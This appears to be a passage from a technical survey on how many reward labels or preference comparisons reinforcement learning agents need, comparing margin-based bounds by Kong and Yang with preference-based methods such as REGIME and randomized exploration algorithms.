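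If the best policy always passes through a pair that is missing from the data, that pair alone makes the right side larger than H, and the guarantee is vacuous. More labels cannot fix this. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers the opposite extreme, where unlabelled data are so plentiful that the transitions are effectively known. The problem then reduces to a linear bandit, in which only the rewards remain to be learned. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) splits the loss into a part fixed by the dataset and a part that labels can reduce. In a small test, its method needed 12 chosen labels, while uniform sampling needed 132.

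### The simulation

Kong and Yang tested their method for a newly explored environment on a small random example. The example has two steps and 20 states, with 10 actions at the first step and 3 at the second. The simulated judge's response is linear in five random features, and Δ can be adjusted by removing borderline states. The agent explored for 2,000 episodes (the paper calls them environment steps, but elsewhere uses the same symbol for episodes). The results are averages over 100 trials.

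At Δ = 0.05, reaching an average loss of 0.02 took about 70 actively chosen queries, or about 200 drawn uniformly from the exploration data. Reaching 0.01 took about 150 actively chosen queries. With 100 queries, the average loss was 0.05 for Δ = 0.02, 0.02 for Δ = 0.05, and 0.005 for Δ = 0.1.

For this problem, the worst-case expression H·dim(F)²/Δ² equals 2 × 25/0.0025 = 20,000, even without its constants and logarithms. One reason for the gap is that the theorem requires the correct reward for every pair in the pool, including those closest to 50–50. An agent can find a good policy with far fewer correct rewards. For example, when a state has two good actions, the agent only has to find one of them.

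The comparison with uniform sampling is good evidence that choosing queries helps when the reward is linear in known features. The environment is too small to show much more. The starting state is fixed, so there are only 10 state-action pairs at the first step and at most 60 at the second. Seventy queries could label each pair once, although at this noise level a single label can be wrong up to 45% of the time. Exploration is also easy because every action leads to a broad random spread of next states. An agent acting at random would visit each second-step pair about 33 times on average.

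Halving the loss from 0.02 to 0.01 took roughly twice as many labels. This is consistent with a label count that does not depend on ε, because the theorem applies only once there are enough labels to get every reward right. With 70 or 150 queries, some rewards are still wrong in some trials, and more labels make such errors rarer. Testing the theorem's central claim would require increasing the number of episodes and checking whether the number of labels needed stays the same. Kong and Yang kept the episodes at 2,000, and with at most 70 distinct pairs, even labelling every pair many times would take only a fixed number of labels.

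## What the constant query count depends on

The claim that the number of labels need not grow with the number of episodes rests on Kong and Yang's proof, which relies on five assumptions about the reward and the judge:

- The judge's response function f⋆ belongs to the reward class F.
- The dimension of F is small.
- At every state-action pair, f⋆ is more than Δ away from 1/2.
- The judge's answers are independent, even when the same pair comes up again.
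- The true reward is the judge's more likely answer.

### Why noisy labels need a margin

Suppose a task has one step and two actions. The first action has a known reward of 1/2. The reward of the second is the probability that the judge approves of it, which is either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. An agent that picks the worse action loses ε, and one that flips a coin loses ε/2 on average. To do better, the agent has to find out whether the second action's reward is above or below 1/2.

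Only labels for the second action help, and each one is like a toss of a slightly biased coin. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how well one toss tells the two coins apart, is about 8ε² here. By a standard result, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, an agent that identifies the right case with probability at least 1 − δ needs at least about this many labels:

n = log(1/(4δ)) / (8ε²)

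With δ = 0.01, this comes to about 160 labels for ε = 0.05 and 16,000 for ε = 0.005. When the reward is a real number and the labels are noisy verdicts, the number of labels must therefore grow as 1/ε², like the number of episodes.

Kong and Yang avoid this by making the reward binary, with a value of 1 if the judge usually approves the action and 0 otherwise. Replacing ε with the margin Δ in the same calculation gives on the order of 1/Δ² labels, no matter how close to optimal the policy has to be. But the goal is coarser, because the reward does not distinguish an action that the judge approves 60% of the time from one that the judge approves 99% of the time.

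With exact labels, a real-valued reward can also be learned from a constant number of labels without any margin, since d well-chosen labels determine a reward that is linear in d features. If the labels are noisy, a constant number may no longer be enough. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) studies one-step problems in which the agent looks for the action with the highest average reward. For some of its reward classes, one query is enough without noise, but no number of queries is enough when the noise has variance 1.

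An expert who makes no errors can be as informative as exact labels. In *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (Amortila, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), the agent asks an expert which action to take in a state. It assumes that the expert's value function is linear in d features. It explores with a guess of the weights and asks the expert only when it reaches a state where no action fits the guess. Each answer gives a linear equation that does not follow from the earlier ones, and there can be at most d + 1 such equations. Because the agent has to estimate the transitions from samples, the bound is of order d·log(1/ε), which is not constant but grows very slowly as ε shrinks. Any agent with a polynomial exploration budget needs at least on the order of √d expert queries in this setting, up to logarithmic factors.

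### When there is no margin

The robot arm example has no margin, because with f⋆ = 0.9 − 0.2g − 0.6t, a move with grip g = 0.5 and tilt t = 0.5 has an approval rate of exactly 1/2. A margin is also impossible whenever the approval rate changes continuously between moves the judge usually accepts and moves the judge usually rejects, since it must equal 1/2 somewhere in between. A margin is more plausible when the outcome is all or nothing, such as whether the robot lands a backflip on its feet.

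A finite record may contain no move with an approval rate of exactly 1/2, but the closest rate gets nearer to 1/2 as the record grows. If the arm's moves are spread evenly over all grips and tilts, the share with an approval rate within x of 1/2 is about 3.3x. The closest of K recorded moves is then typically about 0.3/K away. Using this distance as Δ in dim²/Δ², with dim = 3, gives 1.6 billion labels for 4,000 moves and 26 billion for 16,000. Getting twice as close to optimal takes four times as many moves, and therefore sixteen times as many labels.

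Kong and Yang's Theorem 5 has the same growth. It replaces the margin with a condition called low noise, or Tsybakov noise, which allows borderline pairs but limits how often the agent meets them. For every policy, every step h and every x > 0:

P( |f⋆(s_h, a_h) − 1/2| ≤ x ) < c·x^α

Here c is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. A smaller α allows more borderline pairs. The evenly spread moves have α = 1.

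The algorithm stays the same but uses Δ = (cK)^(−1/α), where K is the number of episodes. At each step, an episode then has a chance below 1/K of producing a pair whose approval rate is within Δ of 1/2. The whole pool contains only about log(H/δ) such pairs, and the algorithm gets the rewards of all the others right. Substituting this Δ into the query bound gives a number of labels of order:

H · dim(F)² · (cK)^(2/α)

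The number of episodes, K, grows as 1/ε², so the number of labels grows as ε^(−4/α), which is 1/ε⁴ when α = 1 and 1/ε⁸ when α = 1/2. Kong and Yang describe the feedback and sample complexity under low noise as similar to the original. The number of episodes is similar, but the theorem no longer shows that the agent needs fewer labels than episodes.

The exponent 4/α is probably larger than necessary, because the proof requires almost every reward in the pool to be right. With or without a margin, the fitted response is within Δ of f⋆ across the pool, so the fitted reward can be wrong only where f⋆ is within Δ of 1/2. At any step, every policy visits such pairs with probability at most c·Δ^α. In a finite environment, where the planner ignores the fitted reward at unvisited pairs, the wrong rewards therefore change a policy's value by at most H·c·Δ^α. Setting this bound to a fixed fraction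 of ε makes the label count grow as ε^(−2/α). The argument needs exploration data that work for every reward function, which takes more episodes but no more labels. Even with the smaller exponent, the number of labels grows as fast as the number of episodes when α = 1.

The proof of Theorem 5 does not require α to be at most 1. If borderline pairs were rare enough for the condition to hold with α above 2, the number of labels would grow more slowly than the number of episodes, and this growth would disappear as α increased. But the condition must hold for every policy, including one that seeks out borderline pairs. If the arm can aim for g = t = 0.5, a policy that always does so makes a borderline move in every episode, and the condition fails for every α above 0.

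### When the margin is unknown

The algorithm needs the margin Δ in advance, because Δ determines how many queries it makes. When Δ is unknown, Kong and Yang try guesses Δ′ of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For each guess, they run the whole procedure and check the fitted response f̃ at every pair in the pool. They accept the result if f̃ is always more than Δ′/2 away from 1/2. This is safe even if the guess is wrong, because f̃ is within Δ′/2 of f⋆, so the two lie on the same side of 1/2. Any guess at or below Δ passes the check, so the last guess is at least Δ/2.

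Each halving quadruples the number of labels, so all the rejected guesses together require about a third as many labels as the accepted one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the procedure uses at most about 5.3 times as many labels as it would if Δ were known.

The check printed in Kong and Yang's Algorithm 5 appears to be reversed. As written, it rejects a guess if f̃ is *more* than Δ′/2 away from 1/2 for some pair, so it would reject every fit that gives a clear answer for even one pair. Their explanation and proof use the opposite test, which rejects a guess if f̃ is too close to 1/2 for some pair.

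Guessing does not help if there is no margin. If the pool contains a pair with an approval rate of exactly 1/2, the procedure can keep quadrupling the number of labels indefinitely. In the robot arm example, it would typically stop only once the guess was of order 1/K, so the label count would again depend on the number of episodes. Users would need to cap the number of guesses and accept some wrong rewards.

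### More than two grades

Kong and Yang also allow rewards with evenly spaced grades 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. With n = 2, the judge answers "bad", "average" or "good". Here f⋆ is the judge's mean grade, and the true reward is the grade nearest to it. If the judge answers "good" half the time and "bad" half the time, the pair's true reward is "average", even though the judge never gives that answer. The margin assumption becomes that f⋆ is more than Δ from every cut-off between neighbouring grades.

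The query bound is still of order H·dim(F)²/Δ², but Δ must now be smaller than 1/(2n), because no mean grade can be further than that from the nearest cut-off. This makes dim(F)²/Δ² more than 4n²·dim(F)². With eleven grades, it is over 400·dim(F)² for each step of the episode.

Approximating a real-valued reward to within ε requires grades at most 2ε apart. This makes Δ smaller than ε, so the bound exceeds dim²/ε². The bound therefore grows as ε shrinks, which it does not do with binary verdicts.

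### A judge who repeats the same mistake

Repeating a query corrects errors when the answers are independent. In the earlier example, each of the four extreme moves gets 25 labels, and their approval rates are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1.

If the judge instead decides once about each move and then repeats the answer, the 100 labels contain no more information than four. All four answers match the more likely verdict with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 40%. In the other 60% of cases, at least one corner has the wrong label, and further queries there won't correct it. For example, if the judge wrongly rejects only the firm grip with a level cup, the least-squares fit is 0.75 − 0.5g − 0.5t, which puts the approval rate of that move at 0.25 instead of 0.7.

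Partial repetition also limits how much information repeated queries can provide. If any two answers about the same pair have a correlation of 0.1, then m answers are equivalent to m/(1 + 0.1·(m − 1)) independent ones. Twenty-five answers are equivalent to about seven independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than ten. Kong and Yang's proof does not cover either case.

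If 0.7 means that 70% of people would approve of the move, the program can ask 25 people once each. If one person's errors on different moves are independent, it can ask that person about 25 slightly different moves near each corner. Kong and Yang's algorithm would then need a rule against repeating a query, and the pool would need enough similar moves. Asking about similar moves doesn't work in a class where every pair has its own unrelated value.

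Some mistakes are shared by all judges across similar moves. Suppose the camera hides the far edge of the table, so people usually approve of moves that leave a cup hanging over it. Then f⋆ is above 1/2 for those moves, and their true reward in Kong and Yang's sense is 1, so the theorem guarantees that the agent will learn to make them. More labels can only make the agent more certain of what the judges would say, and the theorem doesn't cover whether the judges are right.

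### A reward outside the assumed class

The query algorithm chooses pairs where functions in F can still disagree, so it can miss evidence that none of them is right. Suppose the judge prefers a moderate grip, because a loose one drops the cup and a tight one cracks it. The approval rate is 0.9 at g = 0.5 and 0.2 at both extremes, which a linear class cannot represent. The algorithm queries only the corners, where the approval rate is always 0.2, so its fitted function predicts 0.2 for every move. More labels at the corners make this fit look even better. A random sample of the pool would include moderate grips, whose labels would contradict the fit.

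If the class is only slightly wrong, the rewards can still come out right. Suppose some linear function is within ζ of f⋆ at every pair, and the queries follow the G-optimal design described earlier. With n queries, the squared weights of the labels in the fit at any pair add up to at most d/n, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the absolute weights add up to at most √d. The mismatch can therefore shift the fit by up to ζ√d, plus another ζ at the pair itself:

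error from the wrong class ≤ ζ·(1 + √d)

For ζ = 0.05 this is 0.14 with three features and 0.55 with 100. With three features, a judge with a margin of 0.3 leaves enough room for label noise, but with 100 the bound guarantees nothing. Collecting more labels does not reduce this error. Kong and Yang do not analyse a misspecified class. Amortila and colleagues report that their algorithm tolerates some misspecification, but it learns from an expert's actions instead of reward labels.

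### The dimension depends on the question

Even exact labels help little if each one rules out very few possibilities. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, consider a language model that writes answers of N tokens, with k options for each token and one correct answer to every prompt. The reward is noiseless: 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other. They also assume a margin, but it separates the features of correct and incorrect tokens and is unrelated to the judge's reliability.

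They proved that the number of reward queries needed to improve the model on prompts where it starts out no better than guessing can still grow as kᴺ in the worst case. A reward of 0 rules out only one of the kᴺ possible answers, as in the class with a single good state-action pair.

If the judge instead checks after each token whether the answer is right so far, the term kᴺ falls to N·k. For a safe with a four-digit code, this would reduce the number of queries from 10,000 to at most 40. The number of queries a task needs therefore depends partly on what people ask the judge. Both of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's bounds also contain a term that grows as 1/ε, because their algorithm keeps drawing new prompts and checks at least one answer to each.

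A class with a large dimension can still need only a few queries. Brukhim and colleagues take such a class and add one action whose reward encodes the best action. The agent queries the added action, decodes its reward, and tries the action it identifies, so it needs at most two noise-free queries. They use this construction to prove that no dimension of the usual combinatorial kind, including the eluder dimension, can determine how many queries every class needs. The small dimension in Kong and Yang's theorem is therefore sufficient for a small query count but not necessary.

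Computation can be slow even when few queries are needed. Brukhim and colleagues construct another class where two queries are enough, but no algorithm can find the best action in polynomial time unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. Kong and Yang's bonus is easy to compute for linear classes, but in general it requires a search over pairs of functions for every pair in the pool.

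### Acting under a fixed label budget

Other researchers fix the number of labels and ask how large the agent's regret must be, where regret is the total shortfall in reward from the best actions over T rounds. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that picks one of A actions in every round but can see at most B rewards. The paper proves that the agent's worst-case regret is at least of order T·√(A/B). The average loss per round is therefore at least of order √(A/B), so reducing it to ε takes at least on the order of A/ε² labels.

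For rewards that are linear in d features, the lower bound on regret is dT/(80√B), which leads to a label count of order d²/ε². This has the same form as Kong and Yang's dim²/Δ², with ε in place of Δ. The bound does not show that the square is necessary in Kong and Yang's theorem, because it applies to real-valued rewards and the regret of an agent that is already acting.

Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, extended this kind of result to contextual bandits, where the agent sees a new situation in every round before it acts. Their algorithm competes with the best of N given policies, and its regret is of order

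√(A·T·log N) · (1 + √(T/B))

up to further logarithmic factors. The first part is the usual regret when the agent sees every reward. With a million rounds and 10,000 labels, the second part multiplies it by 11. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid the factor √(T/B) in the worst case, up to logarithms. If B stays fixed while T grows, the regret grows in proportion to T, so the average loss never falls to zero.

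These lower bounds are consistent with Kong and Yang's theorem because a fixed margin excludes the hard cases, in which the rewards of different actions are too close to distinguish with B labels. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives an intermediate result, an algorithm that adapts to the problem and queries rewards in only O(log T) rounds.

For multi-step reinforcement learning, Efroni and colleagues give an algorithm that needs one reward query per episode instead of H, without worsening the order of regret. The total number of queries still grows with the number of episodes. Their lower bounds cover only one-step problems. Since these are a special case of reinforcement learning, the 1/ε² growth also applies to reinforcement learning in general, but the bounds do not show how the number of queries must depend on the horizon or the number of states.

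Lee and Kosorok's work also supports querying after exploration. In one of their examples, most rewards carry no information about which action is better, and a free signal after each action marks the few that do. An agent that sees the signal before deciding whether to query needs only one informative label, and its expected regret is at most 1/2 however long it runs. An agent that must decide before seeing the signal can be forced into a regret of at least T/(8B). In the two-phase protocol, the algorithm can use the whole exploration record to choose every query, including the first.

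The learner that needs the fewest queries may perform badly while it learns. Brukhim and colleagues proved that an algorithm with the optimal query complexity d must incur regret linear in d, and that no single algorithm can achieve both the optimal query complexity and the optimal regret. Such a conflict can arise when the most informative actions have low rewards. In the robot arm example, half of the queries concern steeply tilted cups, which the judge usually rejects. Kong and Yang evaluate only the final policy, so their bound does not count the cups that the arm drops while exploring.

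## Asking for comparisons between trajectories

So far the judge has labelled one state-action pair at a time, but people often find it easier to watch two runs of a robot and say which went better. A preference query asks the judge for this kind of comparison, either between two actions in the same state or between two trajectories, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. According to *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026), preferences are often more reliable than numeric ratings but less informative.

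Preference queries also allow real-valued rewards, and the judge never has to state the values. However, the number of labels needed grows as ε shrinks, unlike Kong and Yang's margin-based count.

### The Bradley–Terry–Luce model

To learn a reward from comparisons, an algorithm needs a model of how the judge chooses. Most of the theory uses the Bradley–Terry–Luce model:

P(judge prefers τ¹ to τ⁰) = σ( r(τ¹) − r(τ⁰) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

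Here r(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ. If two trajectories have equal rewards, the judge picks each one 50% of the time. Otherwise, it picks the better one 73% of the time if their rewards differ by 1, 88% if they differ by 2 and 99.3% if they differ by 5.

Adding the same constant to the reward of every trajectory changes neither the judge's answers nor which policy is best, so the algorithm doesn't have to learn that constant. The scale of the reward matters because it describes how consistent the judge is. If the best trajectory's reward is only 1 higher than the worst's, the judge picks the worst one 27% of the time when comparing the two.

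The model also explains why trajectories with closer rewards take more comparisons to tell apart. Suppose a task has only two possible trajectories, whose rewards differ by ε. The judge prefers the better one with probability about 1/2 + ε/4, which is close to a coin toss when ε is small. By the coin-toss argument from the previous section, at least about 2·log(1/(4δ))/ε² comparisons are needed. With δ = 0.01, this is about 640 for ε = 0.1 and 64,000 for ε = 0.01.

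### REGIME step by step

*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) applies the two-phase idea to comparisons. Its algorithm, REGIME, assumes that the reward at each step is linear in d known features, with separate unknown weights for each of the H steps. Let φ(τ) list the features of all the steps of a trajectory τ, and let θ list all the weights, so that the trajectory's total reward is r(τ) = ⟨φ(τ), θ⟩. The value of a policy π is then ⟨φ(π), θ⟩, where φ(π) is the average of φ(τ) over runs of π.

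1. The agent explores without rewards and estimates the transitions. Any reward-free method will do if its estimates are accurate on average along the path of every policy.
2. The algorithm uses these estimates to predict φ(π) for every policy. It then picks the two policies whose predicted features differ most in directions that earlier choices have not covered. It measures this by √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where x is the difference between the two predictions. The matrix Σ starts as a multiple λ of the identity and gains xxᵀ after each choice. The algorithm repeats this until it has N pairs of policies.
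3. The agent runs both policies of each pair in the real environment and records the two trajectories.
4. The judge compares the trajectories in all N pairs, in one batch.
5. The algorithm finds the weights that make the judge's answers most probable under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. This is maximum likelihood estimation.
6. The planner returns the policy with the highest value under the fitted weights and the estimated transitions.

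Suppose the robot arm's reward depends on its average grip and average tilt over a run, each between 0 and 1, and a policy can choose any combination. With λ = 1, REGIME can start by comparing a policy that grips hard and tilts a lot with one that grips loosely and keeps the cup level. The answer can't separate the effects of grip and tilt. Choosing this pair reduces its score √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) from 1.41 to 0.82. Comparing a hard grip and level cup with a loose grip and tilted cup still scores 1.41, so REGIME picks that pair next.

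Kong and Yang choose their queries from data already collected, whereas REGIME has the agent run 2N more episodes designed for the judge to compare. In both methods, the queries do not depend on the judge's answers, and the same data can be reused for other tasks, though REGIME requires those tasks to have rewards that are linear in the same features.

### How many comparisons REGIME needs

Zhan and colleagues' Theorem 1 guarantees an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of comparisons is at least of order:

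N = κ² d² B² R⁴ H⁵ · log(1/δ) / ε²

R bounds the length of each step's feature vector, and B bounds the length of its weight vector. The factor κ measures how little a comparison can reveal about the reward. The theorem itself multiplies H⁴ and R² by λ, but λ must be at least 4HR².

The proof is easiest to follow when the transitions are known. Let π⋆ be the best policy, θ̂ the fitted weights and π̂ the policy that is best under them. Writing ‖x‖_M for √(xᵀMx), the loss is at most:

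V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ ⟨φ(π⋆) − φ(π̂), θ − θ̂⟩ ≤ ‖φ(π⋆) − φ(π̂)‖_Σ⁻¹ · ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ

The first factor on the right measures how poorly the comparisons cover the difference between π⋆ and π̂. It is at most the average over the N choices, like the last bonus in Kong and Yang's proof, and that average is at most about √(2Hd/N), up to a logarithm. The second factor is the error in the weights, measured along the directions that REGIME compared, and it grows only logarithmically with N. The loss therefore shrinks as 1/√N, which is why N grows as 1/ε².

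The number of states does not appear because the judge's answers only have to determine the Hd weights. If the transitions are unknown, errors in the predicted features add to the loss, but the agent can reduce these errors by exploring more. With H = 10, d = 5, ε = 0.1 and B = R = 1, the theorem allows an average error of only about five in a million in the transition probabilities.

For linear MDPs, Zhan and colleagues replace the transition estimates with regressions that predict each policy's features directly. The number of exploration episodes grows roughly as d⁶/ε², with further factors of H, and the formula for the number of comparisons stays the same.

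### The cost of one-sided comparisons

When one trajectory is much better than the other, the judge almost always prefers it, so the answer gives little information about how much better it is. Raising the reward difference from 0 to 1 increases the probability that the judge prefers the better trajectory by 23 percentage points, but raising it from 4 to 5 increases that probability by only about 1 point.

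The slope of the curve, σ′(x), measures this sensitivity. Zhan and colleagues define κ as the largest value of 1/σ′(x) for reward differences up to r_max, the largest total reward of any trajectory. This equals 2 + exp(r_max) + exp(−r_max). Their printed formula has 2·r_max in place of r_max, which would be right if the fit could give trajectories any reward between −r_max and r_max, since two rewards could then differ by as much as 2·r_max.

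| Largest trajectory reward | κ² from the definition | κ² from the printed formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26 | 91 |
| 5 | 23,000 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

With either formula, the count grows exponentially with r_max. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, r_max can be as large as the horizon H, and the count is then exponential in H. Dividing all rewards by 10 doesn't help, because the model would then hold only for a correspondingly less consistent judge.

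This factor can cancel the benefit of separating exploration from labelling. Zhan and colleagues compare REGIME with an earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, which collects a comparison in every round of exploration. With B, R and H left out, the earlier algorithm needs (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² comparisons and REGIME needs κ²d²/ε². With 20 states, 5 actions and 5 features, S²Ad is 10,000. By the definition of κ, κ²d² is about 650 when r_max is 1, so REGIME saves 94% of the comparisons. When r_max is 5, κ²d² is about 566,000 and the saving is less than 2%.

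Part of the count is due to a loose step in the proof. The proof bounds the squared error in the weights by a sum of terms, some with κ² and others with B²R², then replaces the sum with a product. Keeping the sum gives a count of order d²H²(κ² + H²B²R²)/ε². For d = 5, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and B = R = r_max = 1, this is 32 million, compared with 6.5 billion for the product. The count still grows exponentially with r_max.

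REGIME may also make this problem worse by pairing policies with very different features. Such policies often have very different rewards too, which makes the judge's answer predictable.

### Comparing single actions

Zhan and colleagues reduce the exponential factor by asking the judge to compare two actions in the same state. The judge's answers then depend on the advantage A⋆(s, a), which is the change in expected total reward from taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards, compared with acting optimally from the start. The best action has an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative one. The model becomes:

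P(judge prefers a¹ to a⁰ in state s) = σ( A⋆(s, a¹) − A⋆(s, a⁰) )

Two actions can differ by at most B_adv, the size of the worst advantage, which is never larger than r_max. Let κ_adv be κ with B_adv in place of r_max. According to Zhan and colleagues' Theorem 3, learning an ε-optimal policy takes on the order of κ_adv²d²B²R⁴H²·log(1/δ)/ε² comparisons per step of the episode, or H times as many in total. The theorem assumes that the transitions are known and that the advantages are linear in the features. The final policy takes the action with the highest fitted advantage, so no further planning is needed.

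Suppose the robot arm earns a reward of 1 for each of ten cups, and a bad move loses at most two cups. Then r_max is 10 and B_adv is 2, and the squared factor falls from about 5 × 10⁸ to 91. But if one bad move can knock over the whole rack, B_adv is close to 10 and action comparisons help little.

Comparing actions also requires more of the judge. To answer as the model assumes, the judge has to know how well the best policy would do after each action, but the procedure is meant to find that policy. Someone who underestimates how well the arm can recover from a loose grip will give answers that don't fit the model.

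### Asking while exploring

REGIME also has to find the pair of policies whose average features are farthest apart, which is hard to compute. An ordinary planner maximises a sum of rewards over steps, so it can work backwards from the last step. This distance is not such a sum, so it can't be maximised that way. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the search requires maximising a convex function, which is NP-hard in general. The difficulty remains in finite environments with known transitions.

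*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) avoids this search by adding random noise. Its main algorithm, for linear MDPs, asks for comparisons as it explores. In each round it fits the reward weights to the answers so far, adds noise to those weights and to its value estimates, and plans with ordinary dynamic programming. The noise is largest where there is the least data, so the agent sometimes overrates unfamiliar behaviour and tries it. The agent runs both the new policy and the one from the previous round, because two runs of the same policy would become more alike as the policy settled down, and comparing them would reveal little.

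The algorithm does not query every pair. It draws two reward functions from its current distribution and checks how much they disagree about the difference between the two trajectories. If the expected disagreement is above a threshold u, it asks the judge. A higher threshold saves queries but leaves more uncertainty about the reward. Wu and Sun prove these bounds for T rounds, up to logarithmic factors:

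regret ≤ u·T·√d + √T·d³H^(5/2)·γ + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)·γ³

queries ≤ d⁴γ⁴ / u²

Here γ = √(κ + B²). Setting u = T^(−β), for β up to 1/2, gives regret of order T^(1−β) and a query count of order T^(2β). Ignoring all other factors, a million rounds with β = 1/4 gives regret of about 32,000 and about 1,000 queries. With β = 1/2, the regret falls to about 1,000, but the bound then allows a query in every round.

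No algorithm can improve these exponents. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues for one-step problems: any algorithm that guarantees regret of order T^(1−β) must sometimes make order T^(2β) queries. The average regret per round is then ε = T^(−β), so the number of queries is of order 1/ε², the same rate as for REGIME. Reacting to the judge's answers therefore doesn't improve the worst-case dependence on ε, though it can still save queries in easier problems.

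Wu and Sun give a second algorithm for reward and transition classes that need not be linear. It samples a reward model and a transition model from its posterior and plans with them. Its query bound depends on the eluder dimension of the differences in reward between trajectories, because comparisons provide information only about those differences.

Feedback during exploration can also remove the exponential factor. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that write one answer to a prompt. If the judge always compares new answers with those of a weak starting model, the new ones nearly always win, and the labels no longer show which of them are best. The paper's algorithm therefore periodically replaces the comparison model with a better one to keep the comparisons close. It needs on the order of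 d·R_max⁷·log|R|/ε² comparisons, where R_max is the range of the rewards and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. Ignoring other factors, R_max⁷ is larger than κ² when the range is 5 but smaller once it reaches 7.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on comparisons with either its own answers or the starting model's. After the second iteration, its answers beat the starting model's about 87% of the time in both cases, but its average reward was higher when the comparisons were with its own answers (−3.35) than with the starting model's (−4.09). Their theory covers only single answers, so the result doesn't carry over directly to environments with unknown transitions.

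### Choosing comparisons in batches

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also use randomness in place of REGIME's search, but their method works with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm and is not limited to linear MDPs. In the version for finding one good final policy, each round draws random reward weights that vary most in the directions earlier comparisons have covered least. The agent trains a policy for these weights and runs it along with the previous round's policy, and the judge compares the two trajectories. At the end, the algorithm averages the weights fitted in all rounds and trains a policy on the average.

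With probability at least about 8.6%, a random draw explores at least as strongly as an exact search. This is often enough to find an ε-optimal policy after about κd³/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. REGIME's bound is κ²d²/ε², so the new bound is smaller when κ is larger than d, although the two papers calculate κ from different bounds. A single factor of κ is also expected statistically, because estimating a reward difference x to a given accuracy takes a number of labels proportional to 1/σ′(x). Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare their bound with the number of trajectories REGIME needs, which is larger than its number of comparisons.

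This version still needs the judge after every round. A second version collects unlabelled trajectory pairs until their information, measured by the determinant of a matrix like REGIME's Σ, has grown by a fixed factor. It then uses D-optimal design, which is closely related to the G-optimal design described earlier, to pick the most informative pairs in the batch. It adds pairs greedily, with repeats allowed, and stops once labelling the chosen pairs would give as much information as labelling every pair in the batch once.

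The judge can answer all the queries in a batch at once, and the number of batches grows only as d·log T. With five features and typical values for the other constants, 10,000 rounds take at most about 90 batches. This version has a regret guarantee of order √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors. It is not guaranteed to use fewer queries than rounds, since the lower bound rules that out in the worst case.

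Any saving in queries therefore has to be shown by experiment. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested both versions, and a batched version without optimal design, on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They generated the preferences from the task's built-in reward. Over ten runs of 30 rounds each, all three did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The version with optimal design reached the highest reward and used far fewer queries than the others. This is encouraging, but the task is simple and the preferences did not come from people.

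Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, choose all their queries before receiving any answers, as REGIME does. They choose a set of K policies together, rather than one pair at a time, to maximise the information in the states that those policies visit. When choosing the policies, they assume that the judge is equally likely to prefer any of the K options. The problem is then concave in the visit probabilities, so an algorithm can solve it as a series of ordinary planning problems. Their method requires known transitions, and their theorem bounds the error in the reward weights, not the number of queries needed for an ε-optimal policy.

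They used the method to learn which style of image a user likes. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, stood in for the user and chose among four images at each of six steps per episode. The fitted reward predicted about 60% of GPT-4.1-mini's later choices, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy stayed near 60% with as few as 10 training episodes, or 60 choices, whereas randomly selected queries gave worse results as the data shrank.

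Other work changes the assumptions about the judge or the environment. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) allows four possible answers to each comparison, which makes fitting harder because the likelihood can have several local peaks. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies preferences from several imperfect judges, and *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* replaces the linear MDP with a more flexible class. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) skips the reward model and uses the data to decide when to stop asking for comparisons. Its rule follows methods that stop sampling once one option's confidence interval lies above all the others, so clear-cut choices need fewer comparisons.

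The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For the two methods with regret bounds, ε is the average loss per round over a long enough run. The papers scale features and rewards differently, so the table is more useful for comparing the form of the bounds than their size.

| Method | What the judge answers | Queries | Dependence on ε | Feedback rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
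| Kong and Yang | Is this state-action pair good or bad? | H·dim(F)²/Δ² | none | 1 |
| Zhan and colleagues, trajectories | Which trajectory is better? | κ²d²B²R⁴H⁵/ε² | 1/ε² | 1 |
| Zhan and colleagues, actions | Which action is better here? | κ_adv²d²B²R⁴H³/ε² | 1/ε² | 1 |
| Wu and Sun, linear MDPs | Which trajectory is better? | d⁵(κ + B²)²/ε² | 1/ε² | one per query |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, one at a time | Which trajectory is better? | κd³/ε² | 1/ε² | one per query |
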